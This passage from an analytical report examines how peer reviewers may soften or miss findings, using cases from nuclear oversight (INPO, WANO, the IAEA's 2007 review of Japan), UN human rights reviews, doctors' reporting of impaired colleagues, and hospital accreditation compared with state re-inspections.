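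The written evaluation was more restrained. In January 1985 INPO gave Everett a separate paper on managers' "pervasive unwillingness" to correct poor performance, and explained that it did not put such subjective comments in its evaluation reports. This is some of the best evidence for the exchange of confidentiality for candour, because the same visit produced two documents and the franker one was meant for fewer readers. Anyone who read only the evaluation report, which also went to the insurer, would have missed INPO's diagnosis of the underlying problem.

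At the exit meeting in January 1986, the plant's managers challenged INPO's findings and won the argument on four or five. The discussion then stayed on those few points, and Pate worried afterwards that INPO had not got its main message across. In a follow-up letter, he pointed out that the plant would still compare badly with most others even if INPO dropped a fifth of the 431 items. Everett replied that Pate had misread the company's response, and that the company had questioned the debatable findings to help INPO improve its inspections.

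INPO kept the low grade that time, but its decision to raise the grade ten months later looks generous. The October 1986 evaluation had 23 findings that repeated or carried over earlier ones, compared with 25 the year before and 26 the year before that. INPO also told the company that the plant still compared poorly with the rest of the industry. There is no evidence that anyone at INPO believed the plant deserved a 5, so this may have been an honest mistake, but the higher grade gave Everett a sign of progress less than five months before the shutdown.

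Company leaders did not always accept even a clear message. In September 1987 Austin told Pate that an outside consulting firm had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the firm's president told Pate that the problems originated in the corporate organisation, and that the firm had made this clear to Austin and Everett weeks earlier. Pate accused neither side of dishonesty, but thought the company's leaders could not or would not face the problem.

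**Enforcing.** In the 27 months between its first clear warning to the chief executive and the shutdown, INPO brought its evaluations forward, sent a follow-up team, and appealed to Everett in letters and a private meeting. On Pate's account, it used its strongest known forms of pressure only after the government had closed the plant, when it briefed the board committee in August 1987, at the committee's request, and asked the company the following January to show INPO's criticisms to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC.

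INPO's eventual escalation may have helped remove the company's leadership. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, less than a month after Pate's letter, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), an anti-nuclear campaign group. Stoneturn Consultants point to Rees's detailed account of how INPO worked to get managers replaced. But the NRC had also applied pressure in September 1987, when its chairman publicly told Austin and Everett that part of the problem was leadership from the top.

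The NRC had also been slow, although it had the legal power to close the plant. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 and described the operations staff as generally complacent. That November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express concern. Both organisations had long known that the plant was badly run, but the reactors stopped only after outsiders on the night shift reported something inexcusable.

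### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor head

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Corrosion had penetrated six inches, down to the thin stainless steel liner, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 2004, GAO called it the most serious safety issue the American nuclear industry had faced since Three Mile Island.

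NRC investigators concluded that evidence of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998. Dyer, an NRC regional administrator, told the plant's operator that its programme for controlling such corrosion had looked adequate on paper, requiring both cleaning and inspection, but that staff had not carried it out effectively. Maintenance workers had also failed several times to follow up signs of the damage inside the containment building.

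INPO usually evaluated a plant every two years, so it would have visited Davis-Besse about twice between 1998 and the discovery. What it told the managers is not public. Its 1993 report did not mention the reactor head, but that report came at least five years before the earliest evidence the investigators cited.

INPO's teams may never have looked inside the containment building, or may have seen the deposits there and thought they were normal. They may also have noticed the problem and made only a mild suggestion, or given managers a clear warning that the managers ignored. The reviews' confidentiality is meant to encourage reviewers to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they were.

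The NRC, an outside inspector, failed to identify the corrosion and allowed the plant to postpone a shutdown for an inspection that would have involved the affected area. GAO found that weaknesses it and the NRC had already identified in the NRC's programmes had contributed to the incident. Collegial loyalty is therefore a less obvious explanation for whatever INPO missed, since government inspectors without that loyalty missed the corrosion too.

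After Davis-Besse, attention turned to safety culture, meaning whether people in an organisation put safety ahead of competing goals. Ellis testified in 2010 that INPO had recently expanded its work on safety culture significantly, and in 2013 INPO published guidance for everyone from board members to individual workers. INPO had more freedom to work on this than the NRC. When a senator asked in 2004 why the NRC did not regulate safety culture at every plant, its chairman answered that this would amount to managing the plants, according to the transcript in Stoneturn Consultants.

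But INPO had diagnosed a bad culture at Peach Bottom in the 1980s, so the idea was not new to its reviewers. Only INPO and its members can check whether reviewers now make such judgements earlier and put them in the formal report.

### How later assessments judged INPO

Official assessments of INPO have been favourable. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded in 2011 that INPO had been central to the transformation of the nuclear industry, and recommended a similar body for offshore drilling. According to the results Ellis presented to the commission, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 a typical plant produced over 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns, and its workers' collective radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of the earlier level.

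INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this improvement. The NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and owners had a financial incentive to improve because a reactor earns more money when it runs for more of the year. The figures do suggest that peer review did not prevent the industry from becoming much safer. They cannot show how many weaknesses reviewers left out, because plants can improve a great deal even if they receive only half of the criticism they deserve.

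The assessments also rely heavily on what INPO chose to disclose. Stoneturn Consultants, who praised the industry's self-regulation, could not get an interview with anyone at INPO during their two-month study. The National Research Council noted critics' objection that the public cannot tell how serious INPO's findings are or whether plants have dealt with them.

Ellis later doubted that other industries could copy the arrangement. The slides for *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a talk at Stanford University, list several unusual advantages. Nuclear utilities had all lived through the same crisis. They served different regions, competed less than most companies do, and used essentially identical technology with no trade secrets. An engineer from another utility could therefore read the field notes without learning anything that would help a rival.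 Companies that compete for the same customers with secret designs would have good commercial reasons to keep such a reviewer out.

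## International reviews of reactors, regulators and states

INPO works in one country, where its members share an insurer, a regulator and the memory of Three Mile Island. Participants in international reviews have less in common. The host and the reviewers answer to different governments, no one has authority over both, and hosts that didn't want a review have often been able to delay it for years. But foreign reviewers may have less to fear from offending their hosts, because an engineer from Finland, for example, will probably never need a favour from a power station in Japan.

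Nuclear power has three main systems of international peer review. WANO and the IAEA send teams to visit the organization under review. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which nearly every state with a working nuclear plant has joined, governments review each other's written reports.

| | WANO plant review | IAEA mission | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for it | Originally the plant; members must now host one every four years | The host government | Nobody: the treaty requires every member to report |
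| Who reviews | WANO staff and engineers whom WANO recruits from other plants | Experts whom the IAEA selects | The other member states |
| Who sees the result | The plant and its owner | The host government and often the public | The member states; the public gets a summary |
| What follows a bad one | A follow-up visit | A follow-up mission, if the host invites one | Questions at the next meeting |

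None of these reviewers can fine a host or close a plant.

### WANO before and after Fukushima

Nuclear operators founded WANO in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident, because they realised that an accident at one plant would affect every plant. This gave them the same reason as the American operators to be strict with each other, but WANO's early reviews took place only if the host invited them.

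Writing in 2003, Wahlström and colleagues thought that treating the host plant's manager as the customer helped to secure the plant's commitment. A manager who has ordered a review is more likely to act on it, but the manager is also among the people a harsh report embarrasses most. Wahlström and colleagues warned that a team needs enough integrity not to take shortcuts out of "a willingness to please". They drew on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff, so they could not test whether the teams had that integrity.

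Reviewers on international teams may also object to a practice only because it is unfamiliar, and WANO trained its teams to watch for this cultural bias. The precaution is sensible, but it makes it easier for a host to dismiss a true finding as a foreigner's prejudice. WANO's reviewers also had to agree on the importance of each observation, so a single strict reviewer could fail to persuade the rest of the team.

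In *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2011), a talk to students less than five months after the accident, WANO's managing director, Felgate, gave an unusually frank account of how the system was working. WANO had by then reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once. It aimed to review each station every six years, but 21 had gone longer, some of them 10 to 13 years. Weaknesses that reviewers had already reported kept recurring. About 30 of some 440 reactors were "silent", meaning that they reported no events to WANO, although the goal was one report per reactor per year. Of the most important events in 2010, 62 percent were directly related to experience that the industry already had.

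The overdue reviews show that hosts could avoid scrutiny without persuading reviewers to soften their criticism. Felgate did not name the 21 stations. If they were worse than average, the completed reviews gave too favourable a picture of the industry. The reactors that reported nothing may have had little to report, but it would be surprising if 30 of them had nothing other operators could learn from.

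The repeated weaknesses suggest that hosts ignored criticism or could not act on it. This is a separate problem from softening, because reviewers can only repeat a finding that they have written down. Wahlström and colleagues had noticed the same pattern eight years earlier. They suggested that the findings may have been too abstract to connect with anyone's daily work, that the organisation may have been too busy, or that the problem may have had no good solution. WANO's staff told them that WANO had no clear view of how best to deal with repeated findings.

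WANO's governing board set up a commission on 30 March 2011, less than three weeks after the Fukushima accident. All 14 members came from nuclear companies or industry associations. In a talk, Felgate (2012) listed the commission's five recommendations, which included improving WANO's credibility, partly by changing its peer reviews. The recommendation was probably a response to the 2011 figures, which showed that reviews could be several years overdue. Few outsiders would trust such a system, and operators had little reason to rely on it.

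WANO's reviews had also focused more on preventing accidents than on limiting their damage, and they did not examine plant design. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after a tsunami flooded their low-lying pumps and emergency power supplies, so a reviewer who kept to the usual areas could have written an honest report without mentioning that danger. In both talks Felgate asked the students, "Did WANO fail?" WANO must have reviewed Fukushima Daiichi at least once, but its report is confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether it failed there.

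WANO's members approved the commission's recommendations in October 2011. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) published WANO's account of what had changed:

- Members must host a review every four years, where the goal had been every six. A review by another organisation can count if WANO judges it equally rigorous.
- WANO also reviews each company's headquarters every six years, and by 2018 it had reviewed every member's at least once.
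- After each plant review, WANO gives the chief executive a confidential numerical rating of the plant's safety relative to the rest of the world.
- Reviewers now look at preparations for severe accidents and at the storage of used fuel. They check how a plant manages the design features that keep its reactor safe, but they still do not evaluate the design itself.

The first change matters most here because a host that cannot decline has less power over its reviewers. WANO's rating resembles INPO's, but WANO describes it only as feedback for chief executives, while INPO's ratings also affect insurance premiums.

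Better reviews also cannot reveal everything a host wants to hide. In February 2012, four months after the members' vote, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all alternating-current power for 12 minutes. The station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's headquarters.

Much less is known about whether the reforms worked. WANO still says it has "moved towards" a four-year cycle, which suggests that some reviews have been late. As of 2026, its public description of its reviews gives no newer figures for overdue stations, repeated weaknesses or reactors that report nothing. The best evidence of WANO's problems is therefore still the figures its own managing director presented in 2011.

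### What the IAEA told Japan in 2007

The IAEA reviews regulators as well as plants. The teams that review regulators consist mainly of senior regulators from other countries, who compare the host with the agency's safety standards. In June 2007 such a team visited Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the country's nuclear power stations. The Fukushima accident, less than four years later, led to a parliamentary inquiry into the same regulator. Japan is therefore a rare case where a peer review can be compared with a much deeper investigation.

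The Japanese government requested the review described in IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) and set its scope, which covered the safety of nuclear power plants but not radiation protection. The report names ten outside experts from nine countries. Their leader, André-Claude Lacoste, headed the French regulator, which had hosted the first full such review the year before. The IAEA called the exercise "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. It also warned readers not to compare the number of recommendations in different countries' reports, which removes one simple way to spot a lenient team.

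The team spent six days in Japan. It worked from NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials and watched an inspection at one power station. The evening before the review began, the reviewers held a private meeting to share their first impressions. Two NISA liaison officers attended, much as a host's representative sits in on some plant reviews.

The team's remit included NISA's independence. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promoted nuclear power. NISA was part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and both the agency and the ministry promoted nuclear power. The team described this arrangement accurately but concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" from the energy agency and met the standard. Its only proposal on this point was a suggestion,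 the IAEA's milder grade of advice, that the law could reflect this independence "more clearly in future".

The parliamentary inquiry came to a very different conclusion. According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant. Kurokawa, the inquiry's chairman, later described this as regulatory capture. The inquiry's ten members had legal powers to obtain documents, interviewed 1,167 people and held more than 900 hours of hearings.

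| | IAEA team, 2007 | Parliamentary inquiry, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| NISA's position | Inside the agency and ministry that promoted nuclear power | The same bureaucracy regulated and promoted nuclear power |
| NISA's independence | "Effectively independent" of the energy agency | Colluded with the government and TEPCO |
| NISA and the industry | Should continue to foster frank but formal relations | Tacitly let TEPCO delay earthquake reinforcements |
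| Remedy | The law could be clearer | Fundamental reform of regulators and industry |

### Missed, softened or outside the remit?

The team examined independence and ruled on it, so a limited remit does not explain its verdict. It was also aware of NISA's position, which it described in the same paragraph. The remaining possibilities are that the reviewers softened their judgement or that they honestly thought the arrangement was good enough.

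The wording suggests that the team softened its criticism. Japanese law did not need to be clearer if it already made NISA independent, and if it didn't, the team had found a conflict with a basic requirement, which would normally call for a recommendation. The text looks like a compromise between reviewers who were uneasy about the arrangement and others, or a host, who wanted NISA to pass. The verdict was also narrower than the standard, since it declared NISA independent of the energy agency but did not mention the ministry above it, whose minister had delegated NISA its powers and was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. The passage cites the minister's legal duty to put safety first and a ministry plan based on that duty, but gives no example of NISA overruling anyone.

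The summary softened the point further. It listed five high-priority matters, including NISA's division of labour with another safety body and its staffing plans, but not its independence. A minister who read only the summary would not have learned that the question had come up. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, written after the accident, notes that the 2007 team commended Japan for updating its legal framework but does not mention the suggestion about independence.

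This is still an inference from a published text. As far as the available record shows, nobody on the team has publicly admitted to holding a harsher view, and experienced regulators may have seen similar arrangements work elsewhere. The draft notes that the team gave NISA on 30 June may be better evidence. If they judged NISA's independence more severely than the report the IAEA issued on 20 December, someone softened the finding between those dates.

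The reviewers may well have missed the collusion itself, because six days of interviews would rarely reveal a regulator's tacit consent to delays. Some of the evidence did not yet exist. Acton and Hibbs report in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that simulations in 2008 suggested TEPCO had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk, and that NISA heard about them only four days before the accident. But the inquiry found that NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

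The reviewers also had public reasons to be suspicious. Acton and Hibbs write that critics often questioned NISA's independence before the accident, and that foreign regulators had taken a series of earlier incidents as signs of weak oversight. In 2002, TEPCO's top managers had resigned because records had been falsified for a decade. NISA's dependence on industry worried Acton and Hibbs even more than its place in the ministry. NISA relied on a technical support body that employed experts from the nuclear industry, and those on loan might be reluctant to criticise their employers. The IAEA team had noted that this body carried out part of NISA's inspections.

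The IAEA became blunter after the accident. It called for a more independent regulator, and The Japan Times (2011) reported that the government decided to separate NISA from the ministry in response. However, the IAEA's fact-finding team highly praised the plant's operators, whereas a Japanese government commission criticised them for delays in emergency cooling. The praise was not necessarily a sign of leniency, since Acton and Hibbs thought it unfair to put much blame on operators who had worked in the dark, amid explosions, without knowing whether their families were alive.

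Even a clear finding in 2007 might not have changed much. Japan did not apply for the usual follow-up to that review. When another IAEA team criticised the inspection system in 2016, a Japanese official who assisted the team said that the 2007 reviewers had raised the same issue and that Japan had never acted on it. By 2016 Japan had replaced NISA with a new regulator, and the IAEA praised it for quickly creating an independent body with more powers. The team also made recommendations or suggestions in most areas of its review. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020) records the follow-up, which Japan accepted this time.

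### States that review each other's reports

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each state writes a report on its own nuclear safety, the other states read it and send questions, and they all meet about every three years to discuss the answers. The reviewers don't visit plants, so they can raise only problems that a government has disclosed or that they know about from other sources. Reciprocity probably also discourages criticism, because a delegate who asks an awkward question may face one from the same country a few days later.

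The treaty gives reviewers little to measure a state against. Burns (2012), in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, explains that the treaty describes an effective regulator only in general terms and relies on peer review to encourage improvement. Burns, a lawyer who had recently retired from the American NRC, thought the accident revealed a lack of vigilance about accepted principles rather than a gap in the principles themselves. Japan fits that description, since the IAEA's standards already required an independent regulator.

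The member states held a scheduled meeting in April 2011, less than a month after the accident began. Regulators discussed their plans to study the accident, and the states agreed to hold an extra meeting in August 2012. The debates at these meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any government had questioned NISA's independence at an earlier meeting.

In September 2011 all 151 members of the IAEA endorsed an action plan that included stronger peer reviews and more effective national regulators. The plan was mostly voluntary, so a government could endorse all of it and still decide when to invite reviewers. Burns cites press reports that countries disagreed about the plan being voluntary. The European Union went further once, with a round of "stress tests" in which national regulators reassessed 152 reactors in the EU, Switzerland and Ukraine and reviewed one another's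 results. The regulators called for many improvements but did not conclude that any plant had to stop operating.

### Do friendly governments criticise each other less?

The United Nations reviews its members' human rights records in public, so researchers can measure what states keep confidential under the nuclear convention. In the Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, each of the 193 member states comes up for review every few years. The state presents a report on itself, any other member can recommend improvements, and the state must then say which recommendations it accepts.

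The political scientists Terman and Voeten examined 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions and graded the severity of each from 1 to 3. Grade 1 covered praise and requests for very little, such as sharing good practices, while grade 3 asked the state to change its behaviour. They measured how friendly two governments were by how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly, and also looked at military alliances, arms sales and aid.

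Governments made milder recommendations to friendly states. When two states' voting records were closer by one standard deviation, the average severity of the recommendations fell by 0.13 points, a modest effect equal to about 6.5 percent of the distance between the mildest and harshest grades. Recommendations from formal allies were milder by 0.04 points, and those from states that bought arms from the country under review were milder by 0.09. The estimates account for differences between the two countries' human rights records and for each government's general tendency to give or receive harsh comments.

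A state's friends were also more likely to speak at its review, where the other states share only 140 minutes. A government that encourages its friends to sign up can fill much of that time with compliments. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it on its record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. A popular uprising overthrew Tunisia's president less than three years later.

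Fear of direct retaliation is harder to detect. Terman and Voeten checked whether governments were more lenient towards others in the year of their own review, when they had the most to gain from goodwill, and found no evidence that they were. The test is weak because every state knows it will be reviewed eventually, but the result suggests that loyalty to particular partners matters more than a general fear of being reviewed next.

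The study also cannot show that governments softened their real views. States that vote alike may sincerely agree about human rights, and Kwak had the same difficulty separating cultural capture from ideology. Sincere agreement is a somewhat weaker explanation for the results for arms buyers, since a country can buy weapons from a government whose values it doesn't share. But the effect for arms buyers was clearest when the analysis left out voting similarity, so the two explanations overlap.

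States were more likely to accept criticism when it came from friends. They accepted 96 percent of the mildest recommendations and 56 percent of the most demanding ones. For recommendations of the same severity on the same kind of issue, a one-standard-deviation increase in voting similarity made acceptance six percentage points more likely. Among the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. States were also more likely to accept criticism from countries that sold them arms. The results for allies were mixed, and those for aid donors were too inconsistent to rely on.

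Terman and Voeten explain this by what the critic risks. A rival loses nothing by complaining, so the target can dismiss the complaint as an attack on its reputation, whereas a friend risks a useful relationship, so the target concludes that the friend cares about the issue and may yield to protect the relationship. Terman later added in Public Seminar that criticism between friends is more effective but also harder to mobilise. Friendly criticism therefore has the most influence when the target values the relationship and the critic had a good reason to stay silent.

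Another explanation is that friends choose their requests more carefully. A diplomat can ask an ally in private which demands it would accept, and then make only those in public. These recommendations would look demanding and be accepted, but would not influence what the ally does. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to act on it. UPR Info, the organisation that collected the data, found that by the middle of the cycle states had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 percent of the others. This difference may arise because states accept what they already intend to do.

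If Terman and Voeten are right, the 2007 team had influence in Japan that NISA's domestic critics lacked. Japan had invited the team, whose leader ran a respected regulator in another country that relied heavily on nuclear power. The government could not easily have dismissed a blunt recommendation on independence from this team as hostile to the industry. But Japan also ignored what the team told it about inspections, so inviting the team and seeing it as friendly were not enough to make the government act.

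## Medicine: surveys of doctors and repeat inspections of hospitals

The published report of a review, such as the IAEA's on Japan, rarely shows whether the reviewers held something back. In medicine, researchers have asked American doctors directly whether they kept quiet about a colleague. Doctors who work together are not formally reviewing each other, but they face a similar choice when they notice something wrong. State inspectors also used to re-inspect some American hospitals soon after a visit by an accreditor with roots in the industry, which provides a benchmark for the accreditor's findings.

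### Doctors who knew about a dangerous colleague

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 survey of American doctors in seven specialties. Of 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 (64.4 percent) replied. About 17 percent (309 doctors) said that in the past three years they had had direct personal knowledge of a doctor in their hospital, group or practice who was incompetent or impaired, for example by alcohol or illness. Of these, 67 percent said they had reported the most recent case to their hospital or another authority. The other third had not, although the American Medical Association's code of ethics requires doctors to report such colleagues and many states legally require it in cases of impairment.

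The researchers asked all 309 doctors whether particular reasons had kept them from reporting a colleague at any time in those three years. Each doctor could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
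| The colleague would be punished excessively | 9% |

These shares look small partly because the 309 doctors include some who always reported. Thirty-six doctors feared retribution. If they were all among the roughly 100 who had not reported their most recent case, fear affected about a third of that group.

The most common reason for not reporting, that someone else was dealing with the problem, may often have been true. If two surgeons know that a third one drinks, and one of them has told the hospital, the other has little to add. The share of doctors who report therefore differs from the share of dangerous colleagues who get reported. If three people know about a colleague and each independently has a 67 percent chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is only about 4 percent (0.33³). That chance is much higher if each assumes that the others have already reported. The same thing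 could happen in a review team when several people notice a weakness outside their own areas.

Some doctors kept quiet because they expected too little to come of a report, and others because they expected the punishment to be too harsh. The second reason fits the prediction that reviewers write milder reports when the consequences for the reviewed party are tougher. But tougher consequences might persuade the first group to speak up, so the survey does not show what the overall effect would be.

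Doctors who worked alone or with one partner reported 44 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in hospitals and 77 percent in universities. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in tiny practices may depend heavily on other doctors for referrals, and so fear retribution or a loss of reputation. They may also not know how to report someone. The first explanation would fit the theory that people hold back when they depend on a few colleagues.

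Another result fits less well with collegial capture. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported 45 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for graduates of American ones. Doctors from underrepresented minorities also reported less often than others, although only 27 of them knew of a case. If loyalty to the profession were the main reason for silence, doctors with weaker ties to it should have reported more often. DesRoches and colleagues think these doctors may feel more vulnerable to retribution. If so, a review team that recruits outsiders to catch shared blind spots will also have to protect them, or they may report less than insiders do even if they notice more.

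### Which way the doctors' answers are likely to err

DesRoches and colleagues consider their figure for doctors who stayed silent a lower bound, because doctors may not want to admit that they failed to report someone. The questionnaires also carried identification numbers, and the survey team telephoned people who had not replied, so a doctor who had broken a legal duty might have worried that someone could trace the answer.

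The figure of 17 percent for doctors who knew of a bad colleague may also be too low. A doctor who has decided to say nothing may come to believe that the colleague isn't so dangerous, and then tell the researchers that they know of nobody. But some of the silence may have been justified. The researchers could not check whether the colleagues were incompetent, and some respondents may have been describing only a disagreement about treatment.

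Doctors' survey answers also differ depending on whether the questions are about principles or conduct. In an earlier survey of 1,662 doctors from the same research institute, 96 percent agreed that doctors should report such colleagues, but 45 percent of those who had encountered one had not done so, according to Relias Media's *Physicians may not report their impaired colleagues*. The fall from 45 percent to a third in the institute's later survey does not prove that doctors became more candid, because the researchers had revised the questions. In a more recent survey by the medical website Medscape, four out of five doctors said they would report an impaired colleague, according to Reese's *Would You Report an Impaired Physician?* (2018), but the older surveys suggest that some of them would not follow through.

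Some problems seem harder to report than others. *Dealing with professional misconduct by colleagues in home care*, a survey of about 240 Dutch nursing staff, found that 35 percent considered it difficult or very difficult to report suspected substandard care, compared with 52 percent for suspected substance abuse. A reviewer may likewise find it easier to report a faulty procedure than to report a manager who drinks.

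Formal peer review can also be too harsh. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed about 120 doctors on a process in which hospitals examine a particular doctor's work more closely. Some 62 percent said the process was applied inconsistently. One wrote that the department's head targeted enemies, and another wrote that nobody ever reported the doctors who generated the most income. The sample is small, and doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But if these comments are accurate, relationships make some findings too harsh and others too lenient, and a department could produce many severe reviews while still protecting the people it values.

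### Who inspects American hospitals

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions on matters such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. Most hospitals qualify through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a private non-profit organisation that accredited 82 percent of the hospitals in Medicare in 2002. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) reports that associations of hospitals, doctors and dentists chose 21 of the 29 members of the commission's board.

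The Joint Commission's inspectors, called surveyors, are only partly peers in the sense used here. The organisation measures hospitals against standards that it develops with a committee including hospitals, government and consumers. It trains and sends its own surveyors, so hospitals do not take turns reviewing one another, and a surveyor has less reason to fear retaliation than an engineer on loan from another nuclear plant. But some surveyors may have close ties to hospitals, since the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, saw reason in 2024 to propose barring accreditors' surveyors from inspecting places where they work, have a financial interest or have been consultants (CMS, 2024).

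Accreditors also have financial ties to the hospitals they inspect. They typically charge hospitals for their services, and an affiliate of the Joint Commission has advised hospitals since 1986, according to GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006). CMS (2026) says a new federal rule limiting accreditors' consulting in the months before re-accreditation will help protect their objectivity. This conflict of interest is more like the one in the Gujarat pollution audits than like collegial capture.

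### What the state inspectors found

For decades, CMS had state agencies re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found, so its findings could not influence theirs. The two inspections were also closer together than in accounting, where the PCAOB might not inspect a firm until years after its peer review.

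GAO examined the results of repeat inspections at 500 hospitals between 2000 and 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning failures to meet at least one of Medicare's conditions, in 157 of the hospitals (31 percent). The Joint Commission had missed them in 123 of those hospitals (78 percent). In total, it had missed 167 of the 241 serious deficiencies that state inspectors found.

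| Type of deficiency | Found by state inspectors | Missed by the Joint Commission | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical environment, including fire safety | 107 | 87 | 81% |
| Patient care and its management | 134 | 80 | 60% |
| All serious deficiencies | 241 | 167 | 69% |

Some of the missed problems were dangerous. At one Texas hospital, staff did not prepare and administer drugs as the law required. At an Alabama hospital, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had done the annual fire alarm inspection.

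State inspectors found ten serious deficiencies in how hospitals organised and supervised their medical staff, and the Joint Commission had missed only one of them. It had missed nine of the ten that concerned patients' rights. This pattern does not look much like doctors protecting doctors. The numbers are small, but they suggest that surveyors' expertise and methods mattered as well as any loyalty to colleagues.

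There is a more specific explanation for fire safety. Since 1995 hospitals had assessed their own compliance with the fire code and drawn up plans, subject to the Joint Commission's approval, to correct any problems. If a hospital was keeping to its plan, surveyors did not record the outstanding deficiencies. A candid surveyor could therefore see an unlit exit and leave it out of the report. The way to prevent such omissions was to change the rule rather than urge surveyors to be braver.

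### The Joint Commission's reply

The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, called the study seriously flawed in a letter that GAO printed with its report. He pointed out that state inspectors had found that accredited hospitals met 98 percent of Medicare's conditions. He also argued that the two sets of inspectors interpreted standards differently and visited at different times, and that GAO had ignored deficiencies that only the Joint Commission found.

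The last objection is strong. Suppose ten hospitals have serious deficiencies and the accreditor finds eight of them. If those eight fix their problems before the state inspectors arrive, the state finds only the other two, and the accreditor appears to have missed every deficient hospital. Its apparent miss rate rises as it gets more problems fixed. So the 78 percent is not the share of all deficient hospitals that the Joint Commission missed.

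But the objection does not account for the 123 hospitals, a quarter of the sample. CMS had compared the two inspections of each hospital and considered whether the problem probably existed when the Joint Commission visited. It also met the Joint Commission to discuss disputed cases and allowed for the two organisations' use of different editions of the fire code, although it may have misjudged some cases.

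The state inspectors were not a consistent benchmark either. They found serious deficiencies in more than 45 percent of their inspections in California, Illinois and Ohio, in under 10 percent in Florida and New York, and in none in Louisiana. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states. If Louisiana's inspectors were lenient, comparing their findings with the Joint Commission's would not reveal anything the Commission missed there.

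Twenty-five years earlier, GAO (1979) had already listed differences in standards and in how the two sides conducted inspections among the system's problems.

### The latest figures

CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) has the most recent official results and covers all the organisations that accredit hospitals for Medicare. Its "disparity rate" is the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed something serious, divided by the number of all hospitals re-inspected, including those with no serious problems. The same results would therefore give a much higher rate under the method GAO used to get 78 percent.

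| Period | Hospitals re-inspected | With serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, as a share of hospitals with deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 (Joint Commission only) | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| October 2019 to March 2020 | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |

The accreditors seem to have done worse in the later periods on both measures, but the samples are small. CMS also counts an inspection as a miss if the accreditor overlooked even one serious deficiency, and the older figures may follow a slightly different rule. The kinds of problems the Joint Commission missed also changed over time. In fiscal year 2019 it missed problems with patient care in 31 percent of its re-inspected hospitals and problems with the building, including fire safety, in 23 percent. In the following months the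 figures were 8 and 35 percent, based on only 26 hospitals.

The disparity rate doesn't measure whether accreditors understate the seriousness of the problems they find. When state inspectors report a serious deficiency, CMS gives the accreditor credit for any comparable finding, even if the accreditor graded it as less serious. An accreditor that recorded every problem but called them all minor would have a disparity rate of zero.

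There is some evidence that accreditors grade deficiencies too mildly. When CMS reviewed their reports, it found some deficiencies graded as less serious than the surveyor's own documentation seemed to justify. Accreditors have a reason to do this, because they must refuse accreditation to a new applicant that has a serious deficiency, and the applicant is a paying customer. CMS could detect the discrepancy because the reports contained both the grades and the surveyors' evidence, but it can't tell whether a surveyor privately thought the problem was worse or misunderstood the scale.

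CMS suspended repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes them as still suspended. CMS has been developing a replacement in which government observers accompany the accreditor's team and score its work. This avoids the problem of different dates, since everyone sees the hospital on the same day. But surveyors know they are being watched, which GAO warned in 2004 can make them more attentive than usual. The new method may therefore show how well they can inspect a hospital rather than how well they normally do.

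Hospitals may also perform better than usual when they expect an inspection. The Joint Commission announced its visits in the years that GAO studied and planned to stop announcing them in 2006. But Slater (2026) reports in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards* that when CMS issued its new rule in June 2026, it cited cases in which accreditors had given advance notice.

### Radiologists who read the same scan

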